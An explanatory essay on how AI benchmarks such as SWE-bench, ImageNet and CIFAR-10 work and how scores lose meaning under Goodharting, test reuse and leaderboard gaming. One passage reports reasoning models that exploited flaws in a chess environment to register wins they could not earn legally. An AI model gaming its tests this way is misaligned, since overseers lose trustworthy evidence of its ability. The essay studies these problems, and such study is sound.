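# How AI benchmarks turn from measures of progress into targets, training data and grounds for funding and hiring

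## What is a benchmark meant to show?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or faulty programs to repair. Researchers publish scores to show that a new method beats an old one, companies quote them when they release a model, and investors and customers take them as a sign of what a system can do. Because so much depends on these scores, people look for ways to raise them, and some of those ways don't make the system any better at the work. This worry is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. How far it applies to AI depends on what a score was supposed to show.

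### One task, from question to score

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, is a convenient example because each of its tasks began as somebody's actual problem. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They paired each issue with the code change a human programmer had made to resolve it. One issue, from the statistical charting library seaborn, is a request for PolyFit, a function that fits a curve through data points, to handle data with missing values.

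An AI system under test gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the repair. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the human repair changed about 33. The system has to find the right place and write a patch, a file listing the lines to change. Answers to a benchmark can be graded by people or other AI models, but here the grader is a program that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which are short pieces of code that check what other code does. One group failed before the human repair and passed after it. The other group passed both before and after, and catches patches that break something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the system never sees the tests. An item counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test, and the benchmark score is the percentage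 of items resolved.

The ability a benchmark is meant to measure is called its *construct*, which here is skill at software engineering. The share of issues resolved is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the construct, and it can overstate or understate that skill. The original test for the PolyFit item covers only data with gaps in both coordinates, so a patch could pass and still fail a user whose data had gaps in only one. Other items have tests so specific that they reject correct repairs, as OpenAI describes in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Passing tests is also only part of a programmer's job. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave early-2025 systems 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The systems often wrote working code that the projects could not easily have used as it stood, because of thin test coverage,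 poor formatting or low general quality.

How Jimenez and colleagues chose their items also shapes the proxy. They started from about 90,000 code changes and kept the 2,294 that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test which failed before the change and passed after it. This filter makes automatic grading possible but excludes every repair for which nobody wrote a test.

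Those 2,294 items are the *test set*, the tasks that developers are supposed to use only for scoring, not for training. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. The original items included vague issues and unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version with 500 items that software developers had checked by hand.

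A *harness* is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. The research group Epoch AI documents its harness in *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt contains the issue, a list of tools for running commands and editing files, a limit on how much text the model may read and write, and an instruction not to change the tests. Epoch blocks network access and deletes the project history from after the issue, which contains the human fix. It runs 484 of the 500 items because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the harness, the test environments and the limits together and reran its key models, and the same models scored significantly higher.

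The 2023 results show the same dependence more clearly. The harness then gave the model no tools. Instead, a search program picked files that looked relevant and pasted them into the prompt. Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the items. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it only the files that the human repair had changed, it resolved 4.8%. When they also hid most of the code in those files, leaving the lines around the repair, it resolved 5.9%, about three times its lowest score. For this reason, SWE-bench publishes both a leaderboard that accepts any combination of model and harness and a comparison in which every model runs in the same minimal harness.

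A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. This happened long ago to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In February 1999, the methods on its leaderboard had error rates from 12% down to 0.7%. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, and researchers treat the problem as solved. A test can also be too hard to tell systems apart. In the first SWE-bench comparison, two versions of one model both scored 0.70%, although one was nearly twice the size of the other.

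### Train on anything except the test

For most of their history, benchmarks have let developers train models on anything except the test set, then ranked the models by their test set scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, calls this rule the field's "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

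The reasoning behind the rule is that of a sample survey. Call the system *f*, and suppose the test set has *n* items, each with an input *x* and whatever the grader needs to judge the answer, *y*. Let the loss ℓ be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error rate on the test is then

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A benchmark is meant to estimate R(f), the system's error rate over all the items of the relevant kind that could have been drawn. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when the error rate on the test items is a fair estimate of R(f). The items must be independent of the system, so it can't have been trained on them, and there must be enough of them, drawn independently from the same population. On a test of 500 items, a system that resolves half has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead on a leaderboard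 may be due to chance.

SWE-bench fits these conditions loosely. Its items come in clusters from 12 projects that, unlike most software, are popular and well maintained. Even a perfectly clean score estimates success only on issues like those in the benchmark, so any wider conclusion needs further argument.

### A way to decide what to fund

The rule spread because of a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research was supported by the US defence research agency DARPA, assigned a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" over one summer. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that researchers of the period promised machine translation or object recognition within a few months or years and never came close to delivering either. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, accused speech recognition researchers of using glamour and deceit to win money.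 According to the linguist Mark Liberman, the United States then funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation between 1975 and 1986.

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way to start again, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount in their textbook chapter *Datasets*. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a neutral government body, build shared collections of recorded speech, and he judged his programme by how well systems recognised that speech. One collection, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments, and was already divided into training and test portions. Liberman and the statistician David Donoho have since called this arrangement the common task method: every team gets the same training data, and a referee runs every team's system on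 data that none of them has seen. A sponsor could then judge progress by whether the error rate was falling, without having to assess anyone's theory of language.

It also changed the research. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist quoted in the chapter, recalls that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". They had started using a tool for checking finished work to decide what to try next.

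Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives almost the opposite account, in which DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark showed that the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and the poor result helped bring on 25 years of scarce funding. This is hard to accept for speech and language, which had nearly continuous support from the mid-1980s onwards. Both accounts could be true if the tests moved money from systems built on hand-written rules to statistical ones, and Freiesleben and Zezulka do credit benchmarking with helping that shift. Either way, funders were using benchmark scores to decide whom to fund from the start.

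### ImageNet

The best-known success of the method came in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that about 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled through an online market for small paid jobs. From 2010 to 2017, its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin, and Quanta Magazine dates the "deep learning revolution" from that result.

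The shared test mattered because it made the result hard to dismiss. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, had been out of favour since the 1990s. According to *Datasets*, one reason was that a rival technique had done about as well on an earlier benchmark of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories instead of ten digits, neural networks were clearly better. A benchmark can therefore settle a dispute between methods, but only for the kind of problem it tests. When researchers later built fresh test sets for ImageNet, scores dropped but the ranking of models largely held.

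### What language models changed

A language model is a neural network that reads and produces text. Developers train one in stages, and each stage involves benchmarks in a different way.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. No one labels this text by hand or has read more than a small fraction of it.

In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training a model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as issues paired with the patches that resolved them. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned models on such pairs from 37 projects outside their test set. The fine-tuned models learned to write patches, whereas the originals had mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code.

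In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A SWE-bench item includes the task and automatic grader required for this kind of training.

Under the common task method, all competitors trained on the same data, so a better score pointed to a better method. Language models have no shared training set, and companies seldom say what is in theirs. One model may outscore another because it has a better design or because it was trained on more text that resembles the test. Hardt compares the models to students, the weaker of whom may score higher by cramming harder for the exam.

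Taking training text from the web also makes it hard to follow the rule against training on the test set. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and so are the fixes people wrote for them, so a developer can train on the test by accident.

Models have also become more general. The 2012 network only labelled photographs, so one test could cover its job. A language model will attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, so developers test it on dozens of benchmarks and often combine the results into one ranking. Hardt points out that such a ranking is a kind of election, with the tasks as voters, and has the known defects of elections. Adding a few weak models to a popular combined benchmark can change the order of the models at the top. Rankings become more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied.

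### Three claims that a score can support

People use the same number to back three claims, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim a benchmark score can support is that *this system did these tasks*. For example, on a given date and in a given harness, it wrote patches that passed the tests for some number of the 500 items. Anyone with the logs can check this. The claim can be wrong if the grader has faults or somebody misreports the run.

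A stronger claim is that *this system ranks above that one*. This requires that both were tested on the same items, that the gap is larger than chance would produce, and that the harness doesn't account for it. If the conclusion is about which model or method is better, it also matters whether one had more training on this kind of task. Hardt regards rankings as the main contribution of benchmarks to science, because in the ImageNet years rankings carried over from one dataset to another even though scores did not.

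Most readers want to know whether a system has a particular ability, and the score is only one premise in that inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion, and A is the set of assumptions needed to reach it. For a claim about ability, A includes that the tasks properly represent the ability (*content validity*) and that the result would hold on other reasonable tests of it (*external validity*). Drawing on educational testing, they advise stating the conclusion precisely, listing its assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each one, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For SWE-bench, "is a good software engineer" might be narrowed to "can often fix reported bugs in well-maintained Python projects when a test exists for the fix".

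Suppose a model had read the human repair of PolyFit during pretraining and reproduced it. Its patch would still pass, so it would still be true that the model did the task. Its ranking above another model would be in doubt if the other model had not read the repair, but might still be correct if both had. Passing the item would be no evidence that the model can repair code it has never seen.

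## Why does a measure get worse when people aim at it?

A model that reproduces a memorised repair scores points without showing the skill that the benchmark is meant to test. Economists and social scientists encountered the same problem in banking and schools decades before anyone ranked language models. Three of them described it in statements that people now treat as one law, although the statements differ in meaning.

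### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Central banks could influence inflation only indirectly, so in the early 1970s many of them tried to control it by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists measure this amount in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had seen many of these relationships break down. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls being struck most by how the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted.

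Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that this fitted "Goodhart's law", the idea that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a joke, and has said that it rested on limited observation without deeper analysis. An oil shock and a property boom and bust in the same period could have upset the relationships anyway. Chance may also explain part of the pattern. If a bank picks whichever of several counts has fitted best so far, some of that fit was probably luck and won't carry over into later years.

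In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about social indicators such as crime rates and school test scores. He argued that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

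Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define success as a higher score on that test. Campbell noted that people were still arguing over whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI developers now have the same argument about benchmarks. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers aimed at general competence.

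The best-known version is from 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", so it sounds like a rule without exceptions. It also describes only what happens to the measure. In Strathern's example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another. That could happen because examiners became lenient or because nearly all the students got better.

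A benchmark that has become a target therefore raises two separate questions: whether the score still shows which system is better, and whether the ability behind the score is rising, standing still or falling. Goodhart and Strathern wrote about the measure, and only Campbell claimed that the work itself suffers.

### Selecting on luck and preparation

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In the simplest, which they call regressional, selecting the highest scores selects for high ability, but also for whatever else raised those scores. This happens even if nobody behaves badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

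For a benchmark, write

S = A + P

where S is a system's score, A is its ability and P is the number of points it owes to preparation specific to the test, all measured from their averages across systems. Suppose A and P are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let A have variance 1 and P have variance v. The expected ability of a system that scores s is then

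E[A | S = s] = s × Cov(A, S) / Var(S) = s / (1 + v)

A score 2 above average implies ability 1.6 above average if v is 0.25, but only 1.0 above average if v is 1. Preparation accounts for the rest. A buyer who took the score at face value would overestimate the system in both cases, and by much more when developers differ a lot in how they prepare.

The same model also shows what happens at the top of a leaderboard:

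| | Preparation has variance 0.25 | Preparation has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ability at a score of 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Correlation of score and ability, all systems | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Same correlation within the top 1% of scores | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average ability of the top 1% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Systems in the top 1% all have similar scores, so differences in preparation affect their ranking more. Their scores are a poor guide to which of them is best, but as a group they are far better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome *benign* in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). As selection tightens, the correlation between score and ability among the top systems shrinks towards zero, while their expected ability keeps rising.

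Anyone who knew v could correct for the overestimate by dividing by 1 + v, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism the easiest to beat. The correction wouldn't change the expected order of the systems if every developer's preparation came from the same distribution.

Ability and preparation may also be related. Majka and El-Mhamdi's more general formula replaces 1 / (1 + v) with (1 + c) / (1 + v + 2c), where c is the covariance of the two. Suppose v is again 0.25. If the most able developers also prepare hardest for the test, with c at 0.2, a score of 2 implies ability of about 1.45 instead of 1.6. If weaker developers prepare harder to catch up, with c at −0.2, the same score implies about 1.88. But their extra preparation also narrows the gaps between systems, so the ranking becomes less reliable.

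*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) notes that luck in which items a test contains can raise a score in the same way as preparation. Suppose twenty systems could each resolve exactly half of all possible software issues, and their luck on a 500-issue test is independent. The highest score would be about 54% on average. A buyer who chose the top scorer for its extra four points would get a system no better than the others.

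### When a few errors are enormous

A bell curve makes very large values of P almost impossible, but test-specific advantages may not follow one. Most systems might gain a point or two from familiarity with a test, while one that has memorised the answers gains fifty.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, ability averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 15. For 990 of them, the score equals the ability. The other ten have average ability but have memorised the answers, so they score close to 100. A buyer who picks at random from the systems scoring above 50 gets an average ability of about 62. Raising the cutoff to 80 increases that average to about 75, but at a cutoff of 95 it falls to about 56, because ten of the roughly eleven remaining systems have memorised the answers.

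El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several distributions. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. With exponential errors, which are more often large, and a goal that has an upper limit, harder selection stops helping after a certain point but does no damage. With power-law errors, which are occasionally enormous, and the same kind of goal, harder selection first raises the goal's value and then lowers it until the result is no better than an unselected choice. But if the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the measure stays excellent however hard one selects.

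A high correlation between a measure and its goal gives little protection when the measure's errors have heavy tails. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, with such errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can already be counterproductive. With normally distributed errors and the same correlation, their approximation puts that threshold at around the top one in fifty billion.

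El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user, where the designers underestimate how far past recommendations will shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction, about 61,000 points, delivered fewer than 1,000 points of actual satisfaction, while another candidate would have delivered more than 56,000. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

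The outcome is even worse if large errors go together with low ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where selecting for the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The equivalent for benchmarks would be a field where the developers of the weakest systems were also the most likely to train on the answers.

Maier, Maier and David, in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), argue that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can find out how heavy the error's tail is or predict when further optimisation will start to do harm.

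This argument rests on not knowing what the tail looks like. It gives a good reason to be careful, but it includes no measurement of an actual error distribution, and the theorems it relies on cover only particular families of distributions. It also fits benchmarks less well than human preferences. "Can fix reported bugs in Python projects" is a much narrower goal than "does what people want", and an evaluator can check it in a second way.

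### Leaving the range where the score worked

Selecting for high scores can also push systems into a range where the old relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism extremal, and give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In weaker winds its readings track wind damage well, so no amount of data from ordinary days would reveal the fault.

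Something similar could happen on SWE-bench Verified. Among systems that score between 20% and 60%, a higher score probably goes with more skill at fixing bugs, because the additional items solved are mostly ordinary bugs. Near the top, a larger share of the unsolved items have tests so specific that they reject correct fixes. A system can pass those tests only by guessing what they expect or by having seen them. The last ten points would then measure something different from the first sixty, although each item counts the same.

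A measure can also be accurate only in certain circumstances. Maier and colleagues describe an image recogniser that learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them and could fail on an insect against an unusual background. It would score highly on a test set of ordinary nature photographs, and the score would accurately reflect its performance on such photographs.

*Embedded Agency* compares this mechanism to extrapolation and selection on noise to interpolation. An evaluator can estimate the effect of noise from the systems already tested. Those systems provide no estimate of what happens above their highest score, so the correction for noise does not help here.

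### Raising the score without raising its cause

The mechanisms so far involve choosing among existing systems. A developer can also change a system, and whether a change that raises the score also raises ability depends on why the two were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures of this type causal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how true and measured reward diverge in training, has an example about answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, length correlates with quality, and a model that grades answers may learn to favour long ones. A developer who then trains a system to write longer answers will gain points from this grader without making the answers more informative, so length stops being a reliable sign of quality.

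Aiming at a measure sometimes improves a real skill that is only part of what the evaluator wanted to know about. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores rise on two different tests, but the correlation between the tests probably falls, because the pupils now differ less in a skill that raises scores on both. They add that the overall outcome needn't be worse. Similarly, a language model that learns to check its answer format before submitting has learned something useful, but a jump in its score would be weak evidence that it reasons better.

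People can also change a score without changing what it measures. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes the grades. Benchmark scores can change this way without any dishonesty, as they did when Epoch AI upgraded its harness. Someone comparing an old score with a new one would have seen progress in a model that hadn't changed.

### Deliberate gaming

In the fourth mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial, someone knows how the evaluator will decide and has different aims from the evaluator. Their best-known illustration is the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. After that, the number of dead cobras was no longer a reasonable sign that there were fewer live ones.

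A developer who games a benchmark will look for its weakest points and use whichever are available. They could look for items with faulty graders, train a system to produce long answers because a grader favours them, or obtain the test questions, as the Texarkana contractors did. This raises the score much faster than chance or honest misjudgement would. Evaluators therefore write rules specifically against gaming, and they can't assume that the error in next year's scores will resemble the error in last year's.

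An AI system can also game the test it is taking. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider deliberate manipulation because the models it studied were not powerful enough for it. Maier and colleagues cite a later experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a chess program. Once they inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win, which a benchmark that counted wins would have scored as a success.

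### Effort goes where the points are

Even an honest developer may prefer work that raises a score over work that improves a system. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. Higher pay for the measured results leads the worker to put more effort into those tasks and less into the others, because time spent on the others now means giving up more pay. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore spends less time teaching creative thinking. If the unmeasured work is important enough, and the teacher would do some of it anyway, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus for scores.

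Suppose an AI developer has ten units of effort to divide between general and test-specific work. A unit of general work, such as finding better training methods, adds 1 to the benchmark score and 1 to ability. A unit of test-specific work, such as practising the benchmark's question format, adds 3 to the score but only 0.2 to ability. Ten units of general work raise both by 10. An even split raises the score by 20 and ability by 6. Ten units of test-specific work raise the score by 30 and ability by only 2, but a developer will choose this option if funding depends on the score alone.

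Ability still rises, so someone who only compared the system with its predecessor would see progress in both score and ability. The loss is the 8 more points of ability that general work would have added. A big enough prize might make up for this by attracting more effort, but matching the ability gained from 10 units of general work would take 50 units of test-specific work.

The developer may choose differently if customers notice ability. Suppose a point of ability is worth w times as much to the developer as a point of score. A unit of general work is then worth 1 + w and a unit of test-specific work is worth 3 + 0.2w, so the developer switches to general work once w exceeds 2.5. If buyers mostly read leaderboards, w could easily be lower than that.

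The effect on the ranking depends on whether developers do the same kind of work. If two developers of equal ability both do only test-specific work, both scores rise by 30 points and the gap between them doesn't change. If one of them does only general work instead, it falls 20 points behind the other, even though its system improved five times as much. A developer who would prefer to do general work may therefore have to do test-specific work to keep up when the others do it.

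The choice is so extreme in this example because every unit of test-specific work adds the same number of points. In practice the easy gains probably run out. If the first four units added 3 points each and later ones added 0.5, the developer would do four units of test-specific work and six of general work, raising the score by 18 and ability by 6.8.

### When is it harmless to aim at a score?

A measure does not always get worse when people aim at it. In Holmström and Milgrom's setting, the result depends on which kind of work raises the score with the least effort. If a unit of test-specific work added 0.9 points instead of 3, the developer would do only general work, and aiming at the score would produce the full 10 points of ability. A benchmark is a good target to the extent that improving the ability it is meant to measure is the easiest way to score well. This is more likely when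 the tasks are varied, the answers are hard to obtain and the grader is hard to fool.

Selecting on the score also keeps helping when errors are normally distributed or have a lighter tail than ability does. Some loss of information in the score may be worth accepting, as with the pupils who got better at taking tests. In AI, ImageNet is an encouraging case because its ranking largely survived years of developers aiming at it.

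Stories about failed targets can't establish how common the failures are, because people have less reason to write about a target that kept working than about the cobras or the Texarkana contractors. Campbell acknowledged that most of his evidence was anecdotal, and Goodhart's was a few years of monetary data. Finding out whether a particular benchmark has become a worse measure requires data on that benchmark.

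One way to test whether aiming at a benchmark has made it a worse measure is to check how much an independent measure of ability rises for each point gained on the benchmark. This is a better test than the correlation between score and ability among the best systems, which falls even in the benign case. In the ten-unit example, general work adds 1 point of ability per point of score, and test-specific work adds about 0.07. If the rate is the same after the benchmark became a target as it was before, the score has kept its meaning. If the rate has fallen but is still positive, scores are inflated but some of the progress is real. A rate of zero means that the extra points reflect no gain in ability, and a negative rate means that whatever raises the score is making systems worse.

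There can be a loss even when the rate is positive, since the developer who gained 2 points of ability could have gained 10. Detecting this loss requires comparing developers under strong pressure to raise the score with similar developers who weren't.

If every system loses about the same number of points on fresh questions of the same kind, the old ranking is still usable. If the loss is concentrated in a few of the highest scorers, those systems probably had some advantage specific to the old questions. Heavy-tailed error would make the very highest scorers do worse on the independent measure than those just below them.

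All of these checks need a second measure that developers have not prepared for. If they have prepared for both, both scores can rise together and appear to confirm each other, just as general training in test-taking raises a pupil's marks on both tests.

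## Does repeated use spoil a test?

Repeated use can make a test set less reliable even if nobody trains on it or cheats. Developers learn a little about its items from every score, and if they keep only the changes that raise the score, they gradually fit their system to those items. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting* and have worried about it for half a century. *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes a 1973 textbook that describes it as a form of "training on the testing data" that often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive. A 2017 textbook still advised keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work. In practice, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

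### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Suppose a competition has 10,000 yes/no questions, keeps the answers secret and reports the score of every answer sheet submitted. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject fills in 1,000 sheets by tossing a coin. The sheets score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

The contestant throws away the sheets that scored 50% or less. About 500 remain, with an average score of 50.4%. For each question, the contestant then takes the majority answer among these sheets. Their small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 57%. Starting with 10,000 random sheets would raise that score to about 71%.

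The combined sheet would score 50% on fresh questions, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject. The extra points come entirely from what the scores revealed about the secret answers.

A contestant who submitted the same 1,000 sheets and claimed the best one would score only about 51.6%, or 51.9% with 10,000 sheets. Picking a lucky result inflates the score much less than using earlier results to build the next submission.

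Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the general form of this difference. With *n* test items and *k* submissions, and leaving out constant factors, the largest error to expect in a score is

√(log k / n) if the submissions ignore earlier scores

up to √(k / n) if they respond to earlier scores

The first formula reflects ordinary luck. Chance shifts each score by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the luckiest of k scores is shifted more than a typical one, by a factor that grows very slowly with k. In the second case, contestants can combine what they learn from each score.

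For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the formulas give errors of about 3 and 30 percentage points. The contestant's errors of 1.6 and 7 points are smaller because the formulas leave out constant factors, but they grow in the same way. Doubling the first kind of error would take a trillion submissions, while doubling the second would take 4,000.

Feldman and colleagues credit Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt with an attack on yes/no questions that reaches the second rate. Such attacks need surprisingly little feedback. In the coin-toss version, only the final, combined answer sheet depends on earlier scores.

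A team that tries hundreds of settings and keeps whichever raise the score is also selecting for luck, even though its systems don't guess at random like coin tosses. The formula gives the worst case for how much this could inflate scores, but researchers had to test old systems on new questions to measure how much it actually did.

### New photographs for old tests

Researchers had been tuning systems on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small photographs in ten categories, for nearly ten years, so both were good places to look for damage from repeated use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones.

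For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students on the team labelled them, as students had done for the first test. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, paid workers on the same online job market as before to check the labels, and kept 10,000 pictures. They then ran both the old and new tests on models from a decade of research.

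Every model did worse on the new images. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Benchmark and model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop on the skill scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, a standard network | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
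| ImageNet, AlexNet (the 2012 winner) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, older method | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.32 |

The drop on ImageNet wiped out about five years of progress. At first sight that looks like severe overfitting, but a drop can have several causes:

drop = adaptation to the old items + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance is too small to matter here, since a score on 10,000 items has a margin of error of about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models lost fewer points on the new tests than earlier ones did. Adaptation should have had the opposite effect, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

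The order of the models hardly changed either, so a researcher who had chosen a model by its old score would still have chosen well. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet the top model fell to third, but it scored 72.2%, the same as the new first-place model.

Rates above 1 make the old tests look slightly better than they were. When most models score above 90%, even large differences in skill can only show up as a few points, and a harder test spreads the models out again. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each system has a skill *s*, the images have an average difficulty *μ* with variance *σ²*, and

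accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a percentage. Applying the inverse of Φ to the published accuracies undoes the squeezing near the top, and gives the last column of the table.

On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 network and the oldest method lose the same amount, although the network dropped by 2.9 points and the older method by 12.5. This would happen if the new images were harder by a fixed amount for every system. On ImageNet, the best network loses slightly more than the older systems. A little adaptation to the test could cause that, but so could new images that vary more in difficulty.

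Small choices in labelling can make a test much harder or easier. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, using pictures that more workers had accepted as examples of their category. All three sets had correct labels. On pictures that 93% of workers accepted on average, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. At 85% they scored about 3 points lower, and at 73%, the set in the table, about 12 points lower. Acceptance rates don't fully explain the drop, because workers accepted the original test pictures about as often (71%) as those in the hardest new set. But the results show that people following the same instructions can produce tests 14 points apart.

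These results don't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the rates would look the same. Ruling it out requires new items from exactly the same source as the old ones. Such items exist for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. Its standard test set is a 10,000-digit part of a larger one, and researchers later identified the other 50,000 digits. Models tested on these showed no sign of overfitting.

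### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. Since the split is random, the two parts should be equally difficult, and any consistent gap between the scores points to adaptation to the public part.

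*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The largest competition scored by percentage correct had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items. The worst-case formula allows an error of nearly 40 percentage points for a competition of that size, but its public and private scores were almost identical.

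In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by percentage correct, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that their public/private split was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In one of the four biggest competitions, the top submissions' public scores were about a point higher than their private scores, while in another they were lower.

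By a stricter statistical test, the gaps between scores in most of the big competitions were larger than chance would produce, and the most suspicious gaps were among the top submissions. Some overfitting therefore probably occurred. But with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is enough to fail the statistical test, and the effects were mostly under one percentage point.

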